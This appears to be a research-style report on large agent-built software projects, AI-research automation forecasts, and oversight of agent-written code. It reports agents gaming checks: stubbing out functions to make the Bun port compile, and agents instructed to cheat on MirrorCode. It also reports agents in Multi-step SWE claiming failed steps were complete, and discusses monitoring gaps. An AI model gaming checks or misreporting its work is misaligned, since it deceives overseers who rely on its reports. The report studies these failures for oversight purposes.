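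The last addition was the guide that agents write for their successors. Every new agent receives its index page automatically, so agents don't have to remember to look for it, and a line limit forces them to prune. Lin calls this an early experiment with promising results.

### What the comparison leaves open

Cursor changed all of this at once, along with the version control system, so the runs can't show which repairs mattered. The new version control system may have mattered least in the Grok run. Cursor built it to handle about 1,000 commits a second, but the newer Grok team made only about 1,000 in its first two hours. That team didn't need the speed, unless the two systems count commits differently.

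Lin reports one run for each combination of models and harness. If the harness made no difference, the newer one would come out ahead in all four comparisons one time in sixteen. Chance is unlikely to explain a seventyfold drop in conflicts, but the scores alone are weaker evidence. Cursor also picked SQLite because the older harness had struggled with it, which biases the comparison toward the newer one.

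The repairs may not carry over to every model, and a harness that prevents thrashing with one can apparently cause it with another. Lin wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.5, but it went into "runaway spirals" unlike anything he saw from the other models. It seemed more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording in the prompts, and he had no time to adjust them.

Teams with expensive and cheap worker models both eventually passed the full suite. GPT-5.5 workers cost $9,373 of a $10,565 total, while Composer 2.5 workers under Opus 4.8 cost $411 of $1,339. Lin concludes that only a few moments in a large task need the strongest model, mainly the first division of the work and the design decisions. But a costlier planner doesn't guarantee a cheaper project. Fable 5's planning cost slightly less than Opus 4.8's, but the workers under it used several times as many tokens.

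A perfect score also doesn't show that the agents built a complete SQLite, because the suite compares query results and a database must do other things, such as keep its data intact through a power cut. Cursor's staff reviewed the code after each run for cheating and for features built only where the tests would check, but Lin says they have not analysed the published version in depth. SQLite's source code is also public, so it was probably in the models' training data.

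### Rebuilding programs alone

In MirrorCode, agents also rebuild existing programs, but each works alone. Epoch AI and METR chose 25 programs, from small Unix utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. The harness is simple, and compaction lets an agent continue past its context limit.

Final scoring runs on a separate system that doesn't have the original program, so an agent can't pass by calling that program. Epoch AI also told agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current harness.

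The best-known result is for gotree, a program for working with evolutionary trees. The original has about 16,000 lines of Go and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Strictly, gotree remains unsolved, because the best versions passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests. The one failure was an unusual case in a rarely used command that edits dates.

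Requiring a perfect score makes tasks with many tests harder to solve. An agent with an independent 99.9% chance of passing each of gotree's tests would pass all of them only about 13.5% of the time. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that failed runs usually pass at least 90% of the tests. At launch, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Newer models have since replaced all three, and Epoch AI's current leaderboard uses only the medium and large programs, so its scores aren't comparable with these.

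The 19-day run in the Decoder's title was an attempt at one of the largest programs. It cost $2,600, and nobody intervened. That is about $137 a day, compared with about $430 a day for gotree, so a run's length is a poor measure of the work done. The leaderboard now stops each attempt after seven days.

Agents had at least one perfect run on 17 of the 25 programs and a run above 99% on four more, according to the benchmark's paper, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 466*. They struggled most with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also had trouble with a mathematics package and a tool that authenticates email. The Decoder reports that no model solved any task in the largest category, but length alone doesn't determine how hard a program is. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple whose original has 61,000 lines.

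As with SQLite, the models have probably seen much of the original code. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that agents rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on others they seemed to remember. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

### Porting Bun to Rust

The largest finished projects were translations, in which the agents could read the original code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and many of its crashes came from memory mistakes that Rust's compiler rejects. Sumner, who created Bun, used an early version of Claude Fable 5. He now works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the outcome, but he describes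 the failures in unusual detail.

Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote this up as a guide. Agents then determined how long the memory for every data field had to remain valid and recorded that in a second document. He read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another. They shared one folder, and one agent ran a Git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes. Another restored a set of changes, and then an agent ran a command that discards them. Sumner banned those commands. A separate copy of the code for every agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner later spread the agents over four copies, with sixteen agents in each.

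At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, but none of that code worked yet. After they reorganised it into packages that could compile separately, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. A broken build can stop a whole team, but the harness turned this one into a list of tasks by compiling each package once, saving the errors by file and dividing them among the agents. The agents couldn't run the compiler while they worked, and they didn't use Git until the end.

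One agent made each change, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. Even so, when the task was to make every package compile, agents started replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

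Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they work on either version of the program. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and the full suite passed on Linux a day and a half later. By 11 May, it had passed at least once on each of six platforms. Builds kept failing on one platform or another until 14 May, even after one build had passed on all six. Some of these failures may have been regressions from the clean-up work that agents were doing at the time, and others may have come from unreliable tests.

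Sumner merged the new version that day, eleven days after starting, without skipping or deleting any tests. The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In Zig, the argument of an "assert" statement runs in every version of the program. Rust leaves a "debug_assert!" out of release versions, along with any work inside it. One such statement registered a file for automatic reloading, so reloading broke in the released program but still worked in the debug version. In another case, an agent left a temporary number in place, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real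 projects reached. The test suite had more than a million checks but didn't cover these cases.

Sumner spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output, looking for problems and having Claude change the workflow, which he preferred to correcting the code by hand. He also compared a lot of the Rust with the original himself and checked that the tests were really running. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the port since June. Willison (2026) found the new Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code.

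### GitHub's Copilot runtime

GitHub did a similar translation in small steps. Agents translated its Copilot runtime, which is itself a harness, from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks, at a token cost of roughly $120,000 (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). In GitHub's own benchmarks, the new version is at least three times as fast.

Sumner had translated everything at once because he expected a gradual rewrite to need a lot of temporary code. GitHub accepted the temporary code and moved its Copilot runtime to Rust gradually. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) describes how Rust and TypeScript code could call each other during the move, so GitHub could keep releasing new versions. The Rust code was added in 128 pull requests, about nine a week, which is slow enough for people to decide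 on each one. Cursor's browser team had made up to 1,000 commits an hour.

Downie (2026) reports in *Making the migration affordable* that the existing end-to-end tests ran against the new code the whole time. Each agent session had its own branch and its own copy of the files. Fifteen sessions worked on the part of the program that coordinates sessions.

GitHub advertised the project as the work of one engineer and a team of agents, which Jovanović considers true only in a narrow sense. Stephen Toub drove the project, but colleagues built the connections to other software and reviewed the code. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents and estimates that it would have taken a whole team a year or two.

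*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists similar rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord alongside these two, though some are still under way.

### What the finished projects have in common

| Project | What the agents started from | What they could check against | How they stayed out of each other's way | Human part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite, newer harness | The manual | The manual | Planners assigned tasks, a neutral agent resolved conflicts | Review after each run |
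| MirrorCode | A running copy and its documentation | The original program, visible tests | Only one agent | None |
| Bun | The Zig source | The Zig source, existing tests | Separate files and packages, few Git commands | One engineer watching and changing the process |
| Copilot runtime | The TypeScript source | The old version, existing end-to-end tests | A branch and a copy of the files for each session | A lead engineer, with colleagues building and reviewing |

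Any pattern here is tentative, because people are more likely to write about a project that worked. Of the four, only MirrorCode reports its failures as systematically as its successes.

Neither having tests the agents can run nor human attention distinguishes the successes from the failures. Carlini's agents had a nearly complete suite and still broke existing features late in the project, while Cursor's newer SQLite teams passed a suite they never saw. Sumner and Toub steered their projects closely, but Carlini also intervened often, and Lin redesigned the browser team several times without getting polished software. MirrorCode's agents and the SQLite teams finished with nobody steering them, though their programs were mostly much smaller.

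Agents on the successful teams also interfered with one another. Bun's agents began undoing one another's work within minutes, even though they had a detailed plan and each had its own file. Sumner saw this and changed the rules the same day. Cursor had to work out many of its fixes between projects.

All four projects reproduced existing software, so somebody had already decided what the program should do. That alone can't be enough to finish a project, since the C compiler also had a fixed language to implement and GCC to compare with. But Carlini's agents could only run GCC, while Bun's and GitHub's agents could read the code they were replacing, which helps particularly with regressions. The original code has a design that passes all the tests together. When a test fails, an agent can compare the new file with the old one and restore the missing behaviour with less risk of breaking something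 else. In the toy model, this would raise $a$, the chance of a repair, and lower $r$, the chance of damage. An agent without the source has to find such a design itself, and may discover late that its own design can't satisfy the last few tests. MirrorCode agents work without the source, and many of their failed attempts end with more than 90% of the tests passing.

Having the old code also makes failures easier to locate. When GitHub replaced one piece of the runtime and a test began to fail, the obvious places to look were the new piece and its connection to the old code. Carlini got the same benefit when he used GCC to help compile the Linux kernel.

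The comparison between the compiler and Bun isn't clean, because Sumner had a newer model, four times as many agents and about eight times the budget, and he spent most of his time watching the agents. Cursor's SQLite teams are also a partial counterexample, because they reached 100% without source code. But they had a manual that describes the database in far more detail than most new projects get, and a planner that settled the design before dividing the work.

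## What this implies for forecasts of automated AI research

Some forecasters read projects like the C compiler as a sign that AI will soon automate AI research. They reason that agents can finish very large software projects when the results are easy to check, that AI research contains a lot of such work, and that the rest of the research won't become a bottleneck.

The finished projects are good evidence for the first premise, at least where somebody has already decided what the program should do. The third premise is harder to establish, because Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to teams of agents. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would go five times as fast, and better coding agents couldn't speed it up further.

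### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has made the inference in unusual detail. He counts AI research as fully automated if firing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, August 2025), he put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 15%, down from 25% at the start of the year. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026; SWE is software engineering), he raised it to just under 30%, slightly above his estimate at the start of 2025.

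Greenblatt changed his mind partly because of the C compiler and partly because of his own experiments. He wrote a harness and ran it on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years of labour. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or nearly matched a commercial product in some respects, but with bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and he had to remind the agents to keep going, to work on the right measures and to clean up their code. So even his own experiments show agents doing a large amount of work on a huge project without finishing it.

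Greenblatt's explanation is that agents can recover from errors when their work is easy to check. An agent can write a test suite, improve the program against it for as long as the budget lasts, and add tests when it finds gaps. A bad decision then delays the project but rarely ruins it. Easy checking also helps AI companies train models, because a computer can grade the tasks. He thinks performance drops most between tasks the agent can check for itself and tasks that only the developer can check during training. The low scores on Multi-step SWE, where most grading tests were hidden, fit that view.

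He expresses the difference as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. He estimated that the 50% horizon was about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's standard tasks. He had expected a factor of 4, and thought that more than 100 was plausible. His estimate put the horizon for these easily checked tasks between a month and several years in March 2026, and he forecast that it would reach years to decades by the end of that year.

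The Bun port, which Sumner estimated at about three engineer-years, falls in that range. But he watched it throughout, and a published success can't show that agents would finish half of all such projects. MirrorCode reports failures as well as successes, and its best results are on programs that would take a person weeks or months.

### Which research agents can check

Greenblatt doesn't think that most AI research is like this. The table follows his account of which parts are.

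| Research work | Can agents check it cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of an experiment from an exact specification | Yes, by comparing it with a slow, correct version at small scale |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes |
| Testing prompts and harnesses on a good, cheap benchmark | Yes |
| Very small machine-learning experiments | Sometimes, though they may need better ideas than agents have |
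| Building practice tasks for training models, and handling data | Unclear |
| Optimising a full-scale training run | No, because checking takes expensive experiments |
| Choosing ideas, setting up experiments and interpreting results | Usually not, because this takes judgement |

He therefore expects that great skill at checkable software alone would give AI companies a moderate speed-up, after which something else would limit them. He isn't confident, because companies might find ways to turn more of their research into checkable tasks, and because he believes much current progress comes from fairly routine work, where fast engineers with mediocre judgement would already help a lot.

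Greenblatt also tried his harness on a real research problem, improving something that experts had already optimised heavily. The agents made progress equivalent to between a few days and a little over a week of work, far less than the months' worth they made on the software projects. They were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time making small adjustments and waiting for runs to finish. But we can't tell from one problem, chosen for its difficulty, how large the drop is in general.

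### Long tasks, or many short ones

Another explanation for the success of the big software projects is that they are easy to divide. An endless supply of human engineers might be able to rebuild a program even if each stayed for only three days and knew almost nothing about the project. Each would pick a failing test, run the original program to see what should happen, and write the missing code. If they would eventually finish this way, the project requires many three-day tasks but no year-long one, and agents that can do three-day tasks should be able to complete it too.

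Carlini's project, with its 2,000 or so separate sessions, ran much like a relay of engineers who each stay for three days. Those engineers would write code that passes the tests but is hard to maintain, and they would miss whatever the tests don't cover. Projects like Carlini's can be expected to go wrong in the same ways.

Greenblatt largely accepts this. He thinks the horizon on these tasks, measured by the relay, may well be only a few days. But he replies that a relay can still achieve a great deal, because agents are cheap enough to use far more labour than one person would need, and they are good at picking up a project from written notes. Forecasts then depend on how well research can be divided among agents. Separate experiments are easy to divide, but a line of research in which each result changes what to try next is hard to divide, because whoever chooses the next experiment has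 to understand why the earlier ones came out as they did.

### What a 50% horizon leaves out

A 50% horizon of a year sounds like a system that can nearly be trusted with year-long projects. Whether it can depends on how failures are distributed. If an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, its success rate on a task of length $T$ is

$$S(T) = 2^{-T/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. The length at which it succeeds 90% of the time is then

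$$T_{90} = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln 0.9}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.15\,T_{50}.$$

With a 50% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the 90% horizon would be about 300 hours (nearly eight weeks), which is 15% as long. Greenblatt forecast a much wider gap, with a 50% horizon of years to decades and a 90% horizon of hours or days. A 90% horizon of one eight-hour day would be 0.4% of a working year.

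A gap that wide suggests that the tasks differ greatly. Some short tasks contain a step the agent can't do, such as one that needs a new idea, while many long tasks contain none. Greenblatt says in a footnote that the 50% mostly reflects which tasks an agent can do, and to a lesser extent luck on any given task. If so, success also falls slowly as tasks get longer. A Weibull distribution, a standard curve for declining failure rates, gives 42% success at two years when fitted to 90% at one day and 50% at one year. A constant failure rate with the same 50% at one year would give 25%.

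Whether retrying helps an automated agent depends on whether its failures are random or concentrated in tasks it can't do. If every attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, four attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. If the agent could reliably solve half of the tasks and never the rest, four attempts would still solve only half of the tasks. Multi-step SWE looks more like the second case. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 18.5% of runs. If all tasks were equally hard, it would have solved 56% of them within four tries, but it solved 31.9%.

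Data from inside OpenAI show the same pattern in actual research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the company's finding that agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. At a constant failure rate, that would imply an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon is 133 times shorter than an extrapolated 26.7 hours, or about 12 minutes. The 46% success rate and the 12-minute horizon are consistent if roughly 17% of tasks fail however short they are and the rest fail at a constant rate.

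Those 17% would have to be tasks that agents get wrong for reasons unrelated to length. Some may be badly described, and some may be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. Others reflect weaknesses at particular kinds of work. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents handled 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. An average over such different kinds of work doesn't describe any of them very well.

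### Why horizons might grow faster and faster

Greenblatt thinks that horizons on checkable tasks are already growing faster than exponentially, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. A simple model shows how error recovery could do this. Suppose an agent makes $m$ serious mistakes an hour and catches a share $c$ of them before they do lasting damage. Only the rest are fatal, so

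$$T_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{m(1-c)}.$$

At one mistake an hour, an agent that catches 90% of its mistakes has a horizon of about 7 hours. Catching 95% doubles that to 14, and catching 99% raises it to 69. If $c$, the share caught, starts at 90% and rises by one percentage point a month, the horizon first doubles after five months, then after another two and a half, then after just over one more, and it has no limit once $c$ reaches 100%.

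Regressions work against this, because a repair can cause new mistakes. If each repair introduces $b$ new ones on average, and the agent catches nearly all of its mistakes, one original mistake leads to about

$$1 + b + b^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-b}$$

mistakes in total. That is 2 if $b$ is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9, and the horizon shrinks by the same factor. At $b = 1$ the repairs never end. The value of $b$ is likely to rise as the program and the team grow, and a strict continuous integration gate can hold it down only at the cost of rejected work.

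Mistakes that no available check can detect would impose a firmer limit. If 1% of serious mistakes were of this kind, the horizon in the example could never exceed 69 hours, even if the agent fixed all the others. A compiler team can lower that share by writing more tests or comparing more programs with GCC. The share is probably higher in research, where an agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a valid experiment without failing any test. Faster-than-exponential growth on programming tasks is therefore plausible, but it would be a mistake to assume the same growth in research without knowing how agents catch mistakes there.

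### METR's measurements

Most forecasts start from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time people need, that it completes half the time. METR estimates this by having people and models attempt the same tasks and relating each model's success rate to the time people took. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because only 19 tasks took people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time.

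METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially on METR's plot, which had shown time horizons doubling about every four months.

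The human completion times behind the plot are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only a few people had tried. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although with a doubling every four months this shifts a forecast by only about five months. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

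Equal multiples of human time also aren't equal increases in difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Some of the rise in earlier years may have come from crossing this range where difficulty barely increases, and that gain can't be repeated.

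The choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Greenblatt's factor of 20 for easily checked software equals about 17 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Naam found a gap in the other direction. He used each model's general benchmark scores to estimate its horizon on METR's tasks at 80% success, and the result was 33 times longer than the horizon OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. A factor of 33 equals about 20 months of progress. The same model can therefore appear to be a year and a half ahead of METR's trend or well behind it, depending on the work.

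### Agents that do research

Two studies from August 2026 test agents on AI research itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This goes well beyond programming, because the agents had to come up with methods that worked. But they had something close to a test oracle, because each behaviour came with a measurement that showed whether an idea had helped.

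*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to judge research without a measurement to rely on. They had to choose the better of two safety research proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model that guessed would reach 60% on 92 pairs about one time in 25, and this was the best of several models, so it may have had little ability to judge. In a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The rerun gives no sign that newer models have improved, though with so few pairs it isn't good evidence that they are worse.

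Results from METR's new tasks support the same conclusion. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Greenblatt had noticed this weakness when he tried to automate small safety projects. Agents could do straightforward pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks, but their poor judgement was the biggest obstacle. He often worked around it by having them do the project much more thoroughly, including a lot of work with little value. He suspected that judgement improves mainly with pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, where progress is perhaps two or three times slower than AI progress overall.

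### Forecasts since the summer

The biggest change to forecasts in late 2026 came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

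If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training, so doubling the overall rate through algorithms alone means finding better algorithms perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$ matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to

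$$L^{1/2} K^{1/2},$$

and with $K$ unchanged, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's estimate to about 10 times. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

A tenfold speed-up is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's table. By Amdahl's law, agents would need to have taken over at least 90% of what researchers used to spend their time on, including much work he considered hard to check. Perhaps he underestimated how much of that work agents could do, or perhaps AI accounts for less of the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks some of the acceleration came from progress being easier than before, for example because of gains from reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward.

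Self-reports aren't much help in deciding. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company describes a poll of 130 research staff in March 2026, whose median answer was that the model Mythos Preview let them produce about 4 times as much as they could without AI. Greenblatt questioned what that meant in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and wrote that a true fourfold gain would radically shorten his forecasts. People can easily produce four times as much of something without it being four times as useful. On the other hand, his own expectations now look too cautious. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

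Other forecasters have moved much further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of the group, previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. They used several methods:

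| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much staff say AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its tasks | Late 2027 |
| Keep only runs of their model that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress. Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model, from less than three months earlier, put the probability of an acceleration as large as METR's estimate by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues take this as a reason to expect faster progress, but such an unlikely result could also mean that the estimate is wrong.

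OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Naam, the clearest sceptic, argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google should replace extrapolations from benchmarks. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predicted. He acknowledges that he has little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the two sides are mostly looking at different companies.

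They also measure different things. An agent that fails a fifth of its 12-minute tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher quickly spots the failures. That could produce a large speed-up while the horizon for unsupervised work stays short. Full automation removes the researcher who spots the failures, so Naam's figures are more relevant to full automation than to how fast AI companies are moving now. Davidson also distinguishes automating research from a runaway acceleration afterwards. He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that automation is nearer, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later.

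### How much thrashing could delay automation

Thrashing could delay the automation of AI research because research code usually has weaker tests than a compiler. A bug in a training program may make the resulting model slightly worse without crashing anything, and finding it may take another expensive run. A team of agents that broke old features as often as Carlini's did would lack nearly complete tests to catch the breakages. An AI company would also want to build on the same code for years, so poor design decisions would have much longer to do harm than in an eleven-day port.

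However, collisions between agents have proved quite easy to reduce. Cursor's redesigned harness cut merge conflicts about seventyfold with the same model. Greenblatt found that a moderately sophisticated harness got far more out of existing models, and he expected straightforward improvements to bring further large gains. He also found methods that he thought would make the agents' code mostly acceptable. Many experiments are also small, separate programs, so agents running them would collide less.

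The second argument seems stronger for collisions than for regressions. Better merge procedures and cleaner repositories would not help an agent pick better research ideas, so poor research judgement looks like a bigger obstacle to full automation than thrashing. Thrashing could still make the engineering slower and more expensive.

Anthropic's published figures don't show how much thrashing currently slows the company's work. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers were each producing 8 times as many lines of code a day, which Anthropic calls almost certainly an overstatement of the real productivity gain. Cotra's calculation gets from a tenfold gain in labour to a twofold gain in progress without assuming that agents waste any code, so the gap between 8 times the code and twice the progress need not come from wasted work. A better guide would be how many of those lines agents later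 had to rewrite because the code was wrong.

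## Oversight when agents write faster than people can read

When agents write more code, people have more to check. At the end of his account of the C compiler, Carlini noted that someone working alongside an agent can catch its errors as they happen, but warned that with an autonomous team "it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done", when it rarely is. That helps explain his unease about programmers deploying code they have never personally verified.

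### What a supervisor can see

The supervisor of a long run can check test results, the agents' reports, the commit history and the logs, but any of these can make a troubled project look healthy. Test results miss problems that the tests don't cover, such as the C compiler's failure to reject invalid programs. Agents' reports are often wrong. In Multi-step SWE, more than half of the steps that agents reported complete without reservation had failed.

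Commit history shows how active the agents are, which can differ greatly from how much they achieve. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) cites a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which autonomous agents raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%. Bhati attributes the gap to changes now piling up at later stages, such as review and testing, so it isn't all wasted code.

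Logs contain the most detail. Lin recorded every message, action and command output in Cursor's browser project, with timestamps, so he could replay a session. But the agents made about 10 million tool calls in a week, or more than 16 a second. Lin used Cursor's own AI tools to search the logs for patterns and found, for example, that many agents were running the same Git command at once and interfering with each other. Searching for patterns works for problems that recur across many agents, as Lin says the major ones did, but it is less likely to find a single agent that removed a security check.

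Logs can also have gaps. Destefanis and Aste recorded every file that agents opened with the harness's file tools, but missed those opened through shell commands. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models are becoming harder to monitor, based on tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

### More commits than anyone can read

At its peak, Cursor's browser team made about 1,000 commits an hour. A reviewer who spent one minute on each would need nearly 17 hours for every hour of the agents' work. A minute is also very little compared with the work Bhati reports at Google, where the author of an average change spends about an hour actively working on it between sending it for review and submitting it.

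Committing less often doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because each commit may get bigger. GitHub's rewrite of its Copilot runtime added only about nine pull requests a week, but they averaged more than 6,000 lines of Rust each.

A reviewer could instead read a random sample. At one minute each, they can read 60 commits an hour, or 6% of Cursor's peak output. If 10 of the 480 commits they read in an eight-hour day are faulty, the true fault rate is probably between 1% and 4%. That estimate is good enough to notice if quality is getting much worse, provided the reviewer can recognise a fault in a minute. But the sample leaves about 94% of the faulty commits unread.

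On GitHub, most agent pull requests now get some review. In the projects that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined, the share with no review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the rate of about 14% for pull requests written by people. These figures don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers can keep up with the volume, but they miss many bugs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested eight review agents built on four models, along with Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, on 174 real pull requests to Python projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. The best two agents, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, each found about a third of the bugs, including 46% and 49% of the severe ones.

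Pereira and colleagues conclude that such agents should assist human reviewers but not decide what to merge. The two best agents used models from 2025, so agents with newer models may do better. The benchmark has no human score. All of these bugs had got past the project's checks at the time, so an agent that finds a third of them is useful as an extra reviewer, but as the only reviewer it would let most of them through again.

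A reviewer that writes useful comments may still miss most bugs. About 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known bugs. A team choosing a reviewer should therefore test it on changes with known bugs.

Developers also ignore much of what AI reviewers suggest. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that projects adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. More than 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or code improvements, while people also discussed testing and helped one another understand the code. The adopted AI suggestions came with larger increases in code size and complexity than those from people. This is worrying for a long project, because review could add to the code that later agents have to work around. Low adoption doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong. *Go Home Copilot,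 You're Drunk* (2026) cites earlier research in which 60 to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved, and some of those may have been correct comments that nobody had time for.

### The case against human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that people should stop reviewing most agent-written code. Agents can produce hundreds of plausible lines with subtle errors that are hard for a person to notice when reading on a screen. In practice, Monperrus writes, the reviewer approves because the code looks right and the tests pass. He also cites Microsoft research that found human reviews rarely caught deep bugs even before agents arrived.

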